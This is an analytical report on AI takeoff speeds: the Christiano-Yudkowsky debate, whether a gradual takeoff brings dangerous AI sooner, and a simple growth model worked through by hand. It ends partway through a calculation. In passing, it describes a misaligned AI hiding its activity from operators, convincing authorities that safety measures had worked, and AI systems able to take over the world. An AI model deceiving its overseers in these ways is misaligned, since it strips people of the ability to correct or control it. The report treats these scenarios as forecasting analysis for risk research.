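# Slow AI takeoff, earlier transformative AI and the time left to prepare

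## What slow takeoff means and why it is said to bring powerful AI sooner

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People who study the future of AI have disagreed for nearly two decades about what that period will be like. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog. As Scott Alexander retells it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which inventions build on one another over decades or centuries and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected machines to go from human-like ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, in a few hours to a few years.

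How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it comes. "AI timelines" refers to the time from now until AI reaches some stated level. Someone could expect AI to reach human level in 2060 and far surpass it within a week, or to reach human level next year and then take fifteen years to go that far beyond it.

This report distinguishes two levels of AI on the way to superintelligence. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The danger threshold is the capability level at which a system could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The preparation window is the time safety researchers and governments have between now and the danger threshold. Some writers think a slow takeoff would shorten this window by bringing powerful AI sooner,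 although it might be expected to lengthen it.

### Two shapes of takeoff

AI takeoff can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with years along the bottom and the effect of AI on the world up the side. In a gradual takeoff, the curve bends upward early and smoothly because weaker systems have large effects before stronger ones arrive. In a sudden takeoff, the curve stays low for a long time and then jumps because AI has modest effects until very powerful systems appear. Most writers call the gradual takeoff "slow" or "continuous" and the sudden one "fast" or "discontinuous".

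In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander explains how takeoff could be gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeoff, early AI systems such as programming assistants speed up AI research a little, better ones speed it up more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the research themselves. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the late stages take much less. In a sudden takeoff, a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, whenever someone happens to find it. Alexander also describes a world with no takeoff, where progress in AI does not speed up later progress and the field advances at a constant rate.

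A takeoff can be fast and still count as gradual in this debate. Tom Davidson built a model of such a takeoff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and published it in January 2023. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Alexander, writing about the model, compares the gradual curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

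### Christiano's argument

The claim that a gradual takeoff brings powerful AI sooner goes back to *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He starts from the common observation that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one. Somebody will therefore probably have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one.

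The argument depends mostly on the next step, which is about how useful the slightly worse AI would be. Christiano holds that it would also transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the incredibly intelligent AI would. If so, weaker systems will have already transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive. He thinks this pattern has held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

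To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Alexander notes that world output now doubles in about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano predicts that the world economy will spend some years growing at an intermediate speed, already far outside modern experience, before growth becomes explosive. He expected the gap between AI that could produce 50% growth and AI that could produce 100% growth to be years, rather than months or decades. He was not certain, and Alexander reports that he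 gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The word "complete" in the test matters because it means the two intervals can't overlap. In a growing economy, output at least doubles over any four years that contain a one-year doubling, so nearly every takeoff would pass if overlap were allowed.

A takeoff can pass and still look abrupt to the people living through it. A small calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that its output simply adds to human output, and suppose that AI output triples every year. With human output held flat at 100, the figures run like this:

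| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling falls between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before it, total output very nearly doubles, and a little ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling. This economy therefore counts as a "slow" takeoff under Christiano's test, although AI supplied about 1% of output only five years before the end of the table. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would fail the test. On this simple model, the distinction between slow and fast depends only on whether AI output grows more or less than roughly threefold a year.

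Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argued that a gradual takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". The argument mostly rests on comparing a gradual curve and a sudden one that reach superintelligence at the same time. The gradual curve is higher at every earlier point because weaker systems have already been changing the world. On the sudden curve, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without a period of 30% growth in between.

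There is also a causal argument for "sooner" that doesn't require the curves to meet. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon on the forum LessWrong, makes it in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). In a smooth takeoff, people use the AI resources available at each point to make more, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. He therefore weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive earlier on average. Alexander goes further and writes that a slow takeoff will "necessarily be faster", with its curve higher at every point. He argues in a footnote that this isn't just an artifact of where he drew the cliff on his graph, because if there is a great leap to be found, researchers will reach it earlier with AI's help than without it.

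The footnote is a better argument than the picture, because a sudden leap can be drawn at any date, including well before the gradual curve steepens. A lucky insight next spring would bring powerful AI sooner than any amount of steady progress. Alexander's reasoning supports a comparison in which the leap is equally difficult in both scenarios. Help from weaker AI can then only bring the leap closer, provided that the help is real and nobody slows the work down in response to what they see.

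### Would the weaker AI be that useful?

The argument so far depends on Christiano's second step, which Yudkowsky (2021) attacked in a line-by-line reply. He grants that some slightly worse AI will precede the very powerful one, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, added only a little innovation to earlier AI techniques, yet broke the trend in Go performance. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

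His other objections are about the world the weaker AI arrives in. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the remaining delay is bureaucratic. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have reason to lie low, whereas one that could hide everything could act, so a small gain in ability might change behaviour greatly. He also says that Christiano's 3,000% growth misdescribes his view, because he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ends abruptly.

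Christiano and Yudkowsky spent longest on the example of chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants, so a small change in design seems to have had a huge effect. Christiano considers this the best argument against his view but still thinks it is weak. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could have left large improvements in those abilities unmade. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they would make such improvements along the way. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows that a modest addition to a chimpanzee brain opened up many domains at once. He sees no guarantee that weaker AI systems will have time to spread through the economy before researchers find an equivalent addition.

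Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree in the same way about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that produces better AI. Yudkowsky expects it to bring a break with all earlier technology, because no human engineer has ever been able to rewrite and copy himself. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky's cases show that Christiano's second step does not always hold, but they are weaker evidence that it fails where thousands of well-funded people are trying to make each version of a product as useful as they can. His point about bureaucracy matters more for the question of time. A set of slides on Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve around human level from how fast its impact on the world increases. If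 regulators and slow-moving firms keep capable systems out of use, capabilities can rise smoothly while impact stays flat and then jumps. Christiano's test would record a sudden takeoff, because it measures output. Yet the feedback that Arnold describes could already be running, since an AI developer can use its models in its own research before the rest of the economy adopts them.

### The trouble with "slow"

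Writers use "slow" in at least two senses. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff, in which some years separate very powerful AI from incredibly powerful AI, would count as moderate on that scale. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, describes his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view.

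In a 2024 post, Arnold argues that the term "slow takeoff" is misleading. He had long taken it to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time. He thinks Christiano popularised the term and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and later dates, which helped to link the two ideas even though neither implies the other. He worries about policy makers who are just beginning to pay attention to AI, because he expects them to hear "slow" and conclude that they have more time. He asks people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", because a "slow" takeoff may well bring powerful AI sooner than a "fast" one.

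Some readers defended the old terms. In a comment under Arnold's post, one wrote that he uses "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, so a steeper curve is faster even if it starts later. Another compared driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The flight arrives later, but nobody would call it slower. This usage is correct English, but it doesn't help someone who asks when AI will arrive, and the second reader eventually conceded that "fast" is likely to mislead in that conversation.

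Other commenters doubted that any pair of adjectives would be adequate. One objected that "gradual" and "smooth" still suggest progress steady enough for ordinary people to follow and control. Another cared most about duration and gave an example in which the curve is smooth, the takeoff short and the timeline long. Suppose that superintelligence needs a training run of about 10^34 arithmetic operations, and that early transformative AI needs nearly a third as many. The world might wait a long time for either and then get both within a year. A third commenter pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a start and an end and give the time between them in figures.

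The last suggestion is the best, and figures should replace the adjectives wherever they are available. The shape of the curve still has to be described in words, so this report uses "gradual" and "sudden" from here on. Neither term indicates how many years a takeoff lasts or when it begins.

### From "sooner" to "less time"

Most people who have compared gradual and sudden takeoff prefer gradual. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* gives a common reason, which is that people get to see and experiment with precursor systems before any system can cause an existential catastrophe. In Alexander's account of the debate, a gradual takeoff makes it obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns desperate, and leaves time to test slightly-below-human systems and bring governments on board. In a sudden takeoff, he says, conventional wisdom may still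 put transformative AI thirty years away just before it arrives, and the safety work has to be finished without such tests. Christiano broadly agreed, but warned that even a gradual takeoff would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to use those years well if they didn't prepare in advance.

The same argument can also lead to the opposite, worrying conclusion. If weaker AI is so useful and comes so early, the danger may come early too. The steps of this reasoning are below, with the later sections that test each one.

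| Step | Claim | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capability comes with economic usefulness, so AI crosses the danger threshold at about the time it becomes transformative. | *Judging from today's systems how close the threshold is* |
| 2 | Economic usefulness comes earlier on the gradual path than on the sudden one. | *Choosing what to hold fixed when two takeoffs are compared*; *Working out arrival dates with a simple growth model*; *Checking whether useful AI speeds up AI development* |
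| 3 | Safety and governance work must be ready by the time AI crosses the danger threshold. | *Counting calendar years and serial research time*; *Counting the time spent with capable systems* |
| 4 | Therefore the preparation window is shorter on the gradual path. | *Allowing for overhang when progress is slowed or sped up*; *Deciding when a delay is worth most* |

Christiano gives some support for step 1, since he treats fast growth as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. But AI might earn a great deal of money from tasks that give it no means of doing catastrophic harm. Or, if Yudkowsky is right about bureaucracy, AI might become dangerous while its effect on world output is still too small to notice, in which case growth figures would give no warning.

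Optimists and pessimists disagree about step 3. If all the work must be finished by the day AI crosses the threshold, crossing it sooner is worse because less time is left. But some of the work may go much better with capable systems to study and use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, a position associated with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of task.) On that view, the time left to prepare can be years shorter and still be more valuable. Other parts of the work may depend on serial research time, the time taken by research steps that must each wait for the one before, and extra staff cannot make up for its loss.

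Step 4 follows logically from the other three as a statement about calendar years. It is less reliable as a guide to action, because slowing AI down now may leave an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as chips or known techniques, that someone could later turn into capability quickly.

In step 2 of the argument, "earlier" can mean either longer before superintelligence or sooner from today. Christiano meant the first when he wrote that AI would have a larger impact sooner, but the worrying reading depends on the second. Yudkowsky objected to the original graph because the date of superintelligence is not a fixed point that both curves can share. A gradual curve may start to climb well before superintelligence and still start later than a sudden curve would have jumped.

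## Choosing what to hold fixed when two takeoffs are compared

A sudden takeoff could come at any date, so whether a gradual takeoff comes earlier depends on which sudden takeoff it is compared with. Writers choose one by assuming that the two cases share something, such as the year superintelligence arrives or the state of AI today. This assumption can determine the answer by itself, but writers often leave it unstated.

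The dates in this table are invented. They count in years from the start of 2027.

| Path | Transformative AI | Danger threshold | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 3 (start of 2030) | 4 (start of 2031) | 9 (start of 2036) |
| Sudden, same end | 8.5 (mid-2035) | 8.5 (mid-2035) | 9 (start of 2036) |
| Sudden, same start | 3 (start of 2030) | 3 (start of 2030) | 3.5 (mid-2030) |

On the gradual path, people have four years to prepare before AI crosses the danger threshold. That is 4.5 years less than on the sudden path with the same end, and one year more than on the sudden path with the same start. Both comparisons are accurate. The two sudden paths differ from each other by 5.5 years, more than either differs from the gradual one, so in this example the preparation time depends more on when the jump comes than on whether there is one.

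### The same date for superintelligence

Christiano's 2018 argument that a gradual takeoff means a larger impact sooner mostly assumes that the gradual and sudden paths reach superintelligence on the same date. This comparison suits someone who already has a date for superintelligence and wants to know what the years before it will be like. For example, a safety researcher might be convinced that superintelligence will arrive at the start of 2036. She would spend the last six years before then in an economy that AI is transforming if takeoff is gradual, but only the last six months if it is sudden, so she would plan different research for each path.

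The comparison can't show whether a gradual takeoff would leave less time to prepare, because it assumes the answer. If two curves must reach the top at the same time, and one stays low until just before then, the gradual one must cross every lower level earlier. That result doesn't depend on any fact about AI. Alexander's picture in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* has the same problem.

The assumption is easy to spot on a graph, where the two lines meet at the upper right, but harder to spot in prose. One sign is that a writer counts years back from superintelligence and then draws a conclusion about years from now.

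### The same date for the start of takeoff

People who expect a gradual takeoff to give them more time usually measure the time from when AI reaches some level to when it becomes far more powerful. In the table, going from transformative AI to superintelligence takes six years on the gradual path and half a year on either sudden path. That interval is the right figure for an official who wants to know how long she will have to act once takeoff is under way.

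The length of a takeoff doesn't determine when it will begin, so which path comes first again depends on what is assumed about the start dates. If both takeoffs start together, the faster one reaches each remaining level first. An argument about how soon something will happen may depend on such an assumption if it cites a length of time, such as "years rather than weeks".

A fixed-date comparison assumes that one event falls on the same date in both takeoffs. The event can be at the start, at the end or in the middle. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, chooses one in the middle. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those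 fields will make in each calendar year.

On the fast view she describes, AI spends months improving its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, while physical technology hardly changes. It then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines that automate the physical side of making AI, so physical technology starts to speed up before the fixed date of mid-2028. The slow path is therefore ahead of the fast one until that date, then falls behind because the world takes years to become unrecognisable.

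Cotra says in a footnote that she fixed the milestone at 2028 for illustration, and that a slower takeoff would probably also delay it. A reader who skipped the footnote might conclude that the slow view predicts visible change earlier than the fast view. If Cotra is right about the delay, the whole slow curve should be further to the right, and it may no longer show change earlier than the fast one.

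It also matters which event counts as the start. A commenter under Arnold's post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term*, proposes measuring from "wakeup", when AI is capable enough that senior people in government realise what is coming, to the point when a set of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Governments might take unprecedented action in this interval, which is why the commenter cares about it, though they admit that both ends are vague and depend partly on who is in government. Two takeoffs that start together by a technical measure could start at different times by this one, since a government might realise what is coming in 2029 on the gradual path but only after the jump on the sudden path.

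### Yudkowsky's objection to the shared end

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. They can only call the effects "earlier" by counting from the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, and he denied that this moment is "a fixed point in time". Where people place it depends on how they think cognitive ability scales, which is a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

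The reasoning seems to be that someone who expects a jump, as in the chimpanzee example, thinks there is less left to build before superintelligence than someone who expects a gradual takeoff does. A graph that gives both people the same end date therefore probably misrepresents at least one of them.

Yudkowsky also described the graph he considered correct, in which the slow line starts a little before the fast line peaks, rises slowly and reaches its high point later. The gradual path and the sudden path with the same start come close to this. The gradual path becomes transformative at year 3, the sudden path peaks at year 3.5, and the gradual path doesn't reach superintelligence until year 9. On a graph like his, the gradual path can be ahead only briefly and only at low levels of capability.

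This refutes the original picture as an argument about calendar dates, but it doesn't show that a sudden takeoff would come sooner. Yudkowsky's "usually" describes which opinions people tend to hold together, and someone can hold either opinion without the other.

Christiano did not address the objection in the conversation that followed, but several things he said there help to answer it. The simplest answer is that he was describing the world before superintelligence and did not need to say when it would arrive. This reading defends his sentence but makes it useless to anyone asking how much time is left.

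Christiano's remarks about self-improvement give a better answer. He argued that if a world-ending system could improve itself explosively within a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to do it. If he is right, the table's sudden path with the same end could not happen. If the one-day system were due at year 8.5, the one-month system and the danger would both have arrived several years earlier.

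He also expects AI to automate AI research gradually. At some point AI makes the field move twice as fast. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, and the next doubling takes three months. If that is right, the gradual line reaches its high point sooner than it would without AI's help, and perhaps sooner than Yudkowsky drew it.

These answers hold the technology fixed, meaning which discoveries are possible and how hard each one is, and let the dates vary. This gives a real argument that gradual progress brings danger closer, but its strength depends on how long before the explosive system a weaker version appears. Yudkowsky compared the transition to the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which was not quite critical an hour earlier. He expected the gap between AI that is mediocre at self-improvement and AI that is great at it to be about a month, or possibly an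 hour. A gap that short would leave nobody time to do anything.

Christiano said his view would be wrong if human gatekeepers ended up setting the pace of AI research, because AI might then never double the speed of the whole field. His view would also move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, since a leap in spending can produce a leap in results.

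### The same present capability and growth

A forecaster has reason to hold fixed what people can observe now, which is how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. Both paths then start from the same systems at the start of 2027, and either could cross the danger threshold first, whereas the fixed-date comparisons settle the order in advance.

Which path becomes dangerous first remains an open question because forecasters can use current growth to date the gradual path but not a leap. Suppose that the trend, with some feedback from AI to AI research, brings the gradual path to the danger threshold at year 4. If a leap is certain to happen in the next nine years and is equally likely at any moment, it has a four in nine chance of coming before then. If the window is twenty years instead, the chance is one in five. The forecaster has to base those odds on something other than the trend.

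The growth itself can also be hard to measure, because two people can accept every published figure about AI and still disagree about how fast it is growing in the sense that matters. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that the speed at which researchers improve AI is measurable. Yudkowsky said it obviously wasn't, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how the quality of results changes when spending is held constant. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

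Christiano used such measures to estimate how long a takeoff would last. He expected AI's output in any field to rise gradually until it was comparable to human output. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. A takeoff lasting weeks would require the rate of progress to change sharply at just that point, and he saw no reason to expect that.

Two forecasting models with similar starting points give a rough idea of how much feedback changes a forecast date. Open Philanthropy's earlier model, Biological Anchors, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train human-level AI. Davidson built on it by including the help that AI gives to AI research. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the original model gave 2052 and Davidson's gave 2043. Alexander points out that Davidson's date had to be earlier because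 his model adds something that accelerates AI.

The nine-year gap is weak evidence about the size of the effect, though. Alexander suspects that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result matches prevailing opinion, and the Biological Anchors estimate had moved to 2040 by the time he wrote. The gap is also between a model with feedback and one without. Neither model includes a leap, so the gap can't be used as the difference between a gradual takeoff and a sudden one.

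A writer who compares two takeoffs from the same present can also fix their end date without noticing. This happens when the writer extends today's trend to date the gradual takeoff, then places the leap at the far end of the same trend line. Both paths then share an end as well as a start, and the gradual one reaches transformative AI first because of where the writer put the leap.

### The same world with one decision changed

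A company can choose whether to use its newest model in its own research, and a government can choose whether to restrict chip sales, but neither can choose between a gradual takeoff and a sudden one. The useful comparison for them is between the world in which they take the action and the same world in which they don't, with everyone else responding as they really would. The shape of the takeoff and its dates both depend on the decision.

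In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to accelerate AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Suppose that developers on the gradual path begin such a refusal at the start of 2027. Progress would be slower until the refusal ended, and steep afterwards. There is no reason to expect superintelligence at year 9, as on the sudden path with the same end as the gradual one, or at year 3.5, as on the other sudden path. The date would depend on how long the refusal lasted and how much faster AI-assisted research went afterwards, so the developers can't use either sudden path in the table to work out how much time their refusal would gain or lose.

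*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short, and that it is worth giving up time now for more time during takeoff. The first claim is about what tends to occur together, but it can easily be mistaken for a reason to hurry. It might be true only because a single fact about AI, such as whether today's methods are sufficient, determines both when transformative AI arrives and how takeoff unfolds. In that case, hurrying would bring the date forward without slowing takeoff. Giving up time now makes sense only if hurrying causes the slower takeoff, and that needs separate evidence. Other arguments about "buying" or "trading" time are worth checking for the same kind of evidence.

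### Which threshold the dates refer to

After choosing a comparison, one must still choose which event ends the preparation window. The gradual path in the table reaches transformative AI 5.5 years earlier than the sudden path with the same end, the danger threshold 4.5 years earlier, and superintelligence at the same time. Compared with the sudden path with the same start, it reaches transformative AI at the same time, the danger threshold a year later, and superintelligence 5.5 years later. Someone who judges takeoff by world output, as in Christiano's test, is using the transformative column, but a different event might end the preparation window.

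Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, argues against output in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come before any catastrophe, when developers deploy a dangerous system, or years earlier, if less advanced AI has already made the problem much harder to solve.

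His main argument is that faster economic growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities. Each requires some set of abilities, followed by some delay. The two will come at about the same time only if the sets are closely related and the delays are similar. He thinks anyone who expects them to coincide should have to argue for it.

Kokotajlo's examples show how the abilities and the delays could differ. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to do many ordinary jobs for less than people charge. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't do that, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice. Building factories, testing products and finding customers also takes time, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might not even need to conquer anything if it could convince the authorities that its safety measures had worked, when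 many respected people were already saying so. He also imagines rival superpowers keeping their best AI off the market, and persuasion tools that leave the public unable to think clearly about AI risk.

He argues that if the strategically important abilities all arrive together, a sudden takeoff is more likely, and growth won't rise until it is too late to matter. If they arrive separately, the ones that raise growth could come before or after the ones that remove human control.

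Kokotajlo also looks for historical precedents. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was already clear whose culture would dominate the world, though the industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760 and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and a reply in the comments, apparently his own, concedes that the industrial revolution supports part of his case less than he had thought.

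The argument shows that the point of no return and the acceleration of growth can come at different times, but not how far apart or in which order. Kokotajlo acknowledges this and says the point of no return might come when growth accelerates, or years later. Christiano's predictions give a reason to expect some economic warning. He predicted that hundreds of billions of dollars would be spent on automating AI research, and thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to be helpful.

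Yudkowsky doubted it, again because of bureaucracy. He suggested that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and power lines leave plenty of room for growth, and that it is unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

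Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by the pace of physical technology, because it shows how takeoff will feel to people outside the AI companies. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return, such as whether people have had smaller AI failures to learn from and whether most people are worried about the risk. These conditions are harder to graph than output, but they are closer to what someone preparing for AI needs to know.

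Whether danger comes before or after the economic effects can reverse the result of a comparison. The next table keeps the invented dates for both sudden paths and moves only the danger threshold on the gradual path.

| Danger on the gradual path | Against sudden, same end | Against sudden, same start |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2, before AI is transformative | 6.5 years less | 1 year less |
| Year 4, as before | 4.5 years less | 1 year more |
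| Year 7, long after AI is transformative | 1.5 years less | 4 years more |

If AI becomes dangerous before it transforms the economy, the gradual path leaves less time in both comparisons. If it becomes dangerous long afterward, people get four years with AI that is transforming the economy but can't yet cause a catastrophe.

However, the top row makes the doubtful assumption that AI becomes dangerous on the gradual path while its economic effects are still small, yet stays harmless on the sudden paths until the jump. AI also has small economic effects on a sudden path before the jump. If a catastrophe needs only a good persuasion tool, or help with making a pathogen, AI could cross the threshold at about the same date on all three paths, while their curves are still close together. The shape of the takeoff would then make little difference to how long people have to prepare.

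## Working out arrival dates with a simple growth model

A growth equation can calculate arrival dates from assumptions about how hard AI is to improve and how much AI helps with that work, whereas in a fixed-date comparison someone has to choose the date. Sammy Martin, who posts on LessWrong as SDM, published such an equation in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), and it is simple enough to check by hand. It supports the claim that gradual progress brings powerful AI sooner, but partly because the gradual path starts faster in the model.

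### From Bostrom's equation to Martin's

Martin began with an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a system's intelligence rises at a speed equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

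dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence or capability, dI/dt is the speed at which it is changing, O is the effort and R is the difficulty. Bostrom gave no units for any of these. A capability of 4 therefore means only four times the starting level, in whatever sense matters for improving AI. He also described his equations as "intended for illustration only", according to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a critic of the book.

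At first, all the effort comes from people. Call it c and assume that it stays constant. Martin used computing speed as a stand-in for capability, and computing speed has grown exponentially, which means that it gains more in each period the larger it already is. Constant effort can produce that pattern only if the system gets easier to improve as it improves. If the difficulty falls in proportion, so that R = 1/I, the equation becomes

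dI/dt = c × I

Once AI can work on itself without restriction, its own capability adds to the human effort. O is then c + I, and

dI/dt = I × (c + I)

Each gain in capability now adds to the effort and makes the next gain easier. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

In Bostrom's version, AI goes straight from the slower equation to the faster one when it reaches a threshold. Martin wanted to include Christiano's idea that AI which speeds up research slightly will come before AI which speeds it up greatly. He therefore multiplied AI's contribution by a share, f(I), that rises with capability:

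dI/dt = I × (c + f(I) × I)

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − K)))

The share f(I) is the fraction of the system's capability that usefully goes into improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives an example of a very small share. Suppose Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours using its search engine. Making search 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their time, so the improvement would hardly speed up the next one. The share would be much larger for a product that did most of their thinking.

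The second formula is an S-shaped logistic curve that stays between 0 and 1 and equals one half at K, the threshold for self-improvement. The setting d controls how abruptly the share rises. When d is very large, the share is almost zero below K and almost one above it, which gives Bostrom's jump. With d = 0.5 and K = 4, the share is 18% at a capability of 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 4 and 88% at 8. When AI reaches K on the sudden path, it begins to use all its capability to improve itself, whereas on the gradual path it uses only half at that point.

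Setting d to zero makes the share one half at every level. Martin wanted that case to represent a world where AI never contributes to its own progress, so he set the share to zero by hand. He had considered an equation that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, but he preferred Bostrom's because it separates AI's own effort from the effort of the people around it.

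Forecasters still use S-curves for a closely related quantity, the share of AI research that AI does. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI automates follows a logistic curve that levels off at 105% by default, so a capable enough AI automates all coding. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that AI approaches full automation of AI research but never reaches it. The share also approaches 1 without reaching it in Martin's equation, but that makes almost no difference to the dates, which depend much more on the lower part of the curve, where AI is just beginning to help.

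### What Martin found

Martin changed d and kept the other settings the same. With d = 0.5, AI reached the threshold at t = 1.5 in the model's units of time, while with a jump it reached it only after t = 2. The more gradual the change, the earlier growth rose above the exponential trend and the smoother the transition was. He took this as agreement with Christiano.

He also multiplied f(I) by a number, s, to make self-improvement stronger or weaker overall. With s = 0.1, takeoff was much slower even when self-improvement began fairly abruptly. The equation therefore has separate settings for how suddenly takeoff starts and how fast it then goes.

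In his last runs, he checked whether a gradual path would pass Christiano's test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. He set s = 5, c = 1 and K = 3, started from a capability of 1, and timed each doubling. Without self-improvement, a doubling took about 0.7 units of time. He set those 0.7 units equal to 23 years, the time world output now takes to double. This treats capability as if it were world output, an assumption he called irresponsible.

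| Path | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 9 years | 4 years | about 1 year |
| Sudden | 23 years | 23 years | about 1 year |

Only the gradual path passes the test. In the bottom row, the figure of 23 years for the sudden path's second doubling, from 2 to 4, looks wrong. Growth should speed up partway through that doubling, at the threshold of 3, and the equation then gives about 14 years. The sudden path still fails, because it has no period of intermediate growth before the explosion. Martin said these settings were fairly random and only the second set he had tried, so the runs show that the equation can produce Christiano's pattern, but not that the pattern is likely.

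The top row has a more serious problem. Its gradual path starts with a nine-year doubling, which is growth of about 8% a year, while the world economy is growing at about 3%. That faster start alone would make the path arrive early.

### Matching today's growth

A simpler example makes it possible to measure how much this matters. Start from a capability of 1, set K = 4 and c = 0.7, and leave out the extra multiplier s. The time needed to reach any level is the sum, over all the small gains on the way, of each gain divided by the speed of progress at that point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes this sum as an integral:

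t = ∫ dI / (dI/dt)

The sudden path has an exact solution. AI makes no contribution below the threshold, so capability grows at a steady rate of 0.7 and reaches the threshold of 4 at ln(4)/0.7, or 1.98. It then goes from 4 to infinity in a further ln(4.7/4)/0.7, or 0.23, so it runs away at 2.21. The gradual path has to be calculated numerically. With d = 0.5, AI reaches the threshold at 1.09 and runs away at 1.37.

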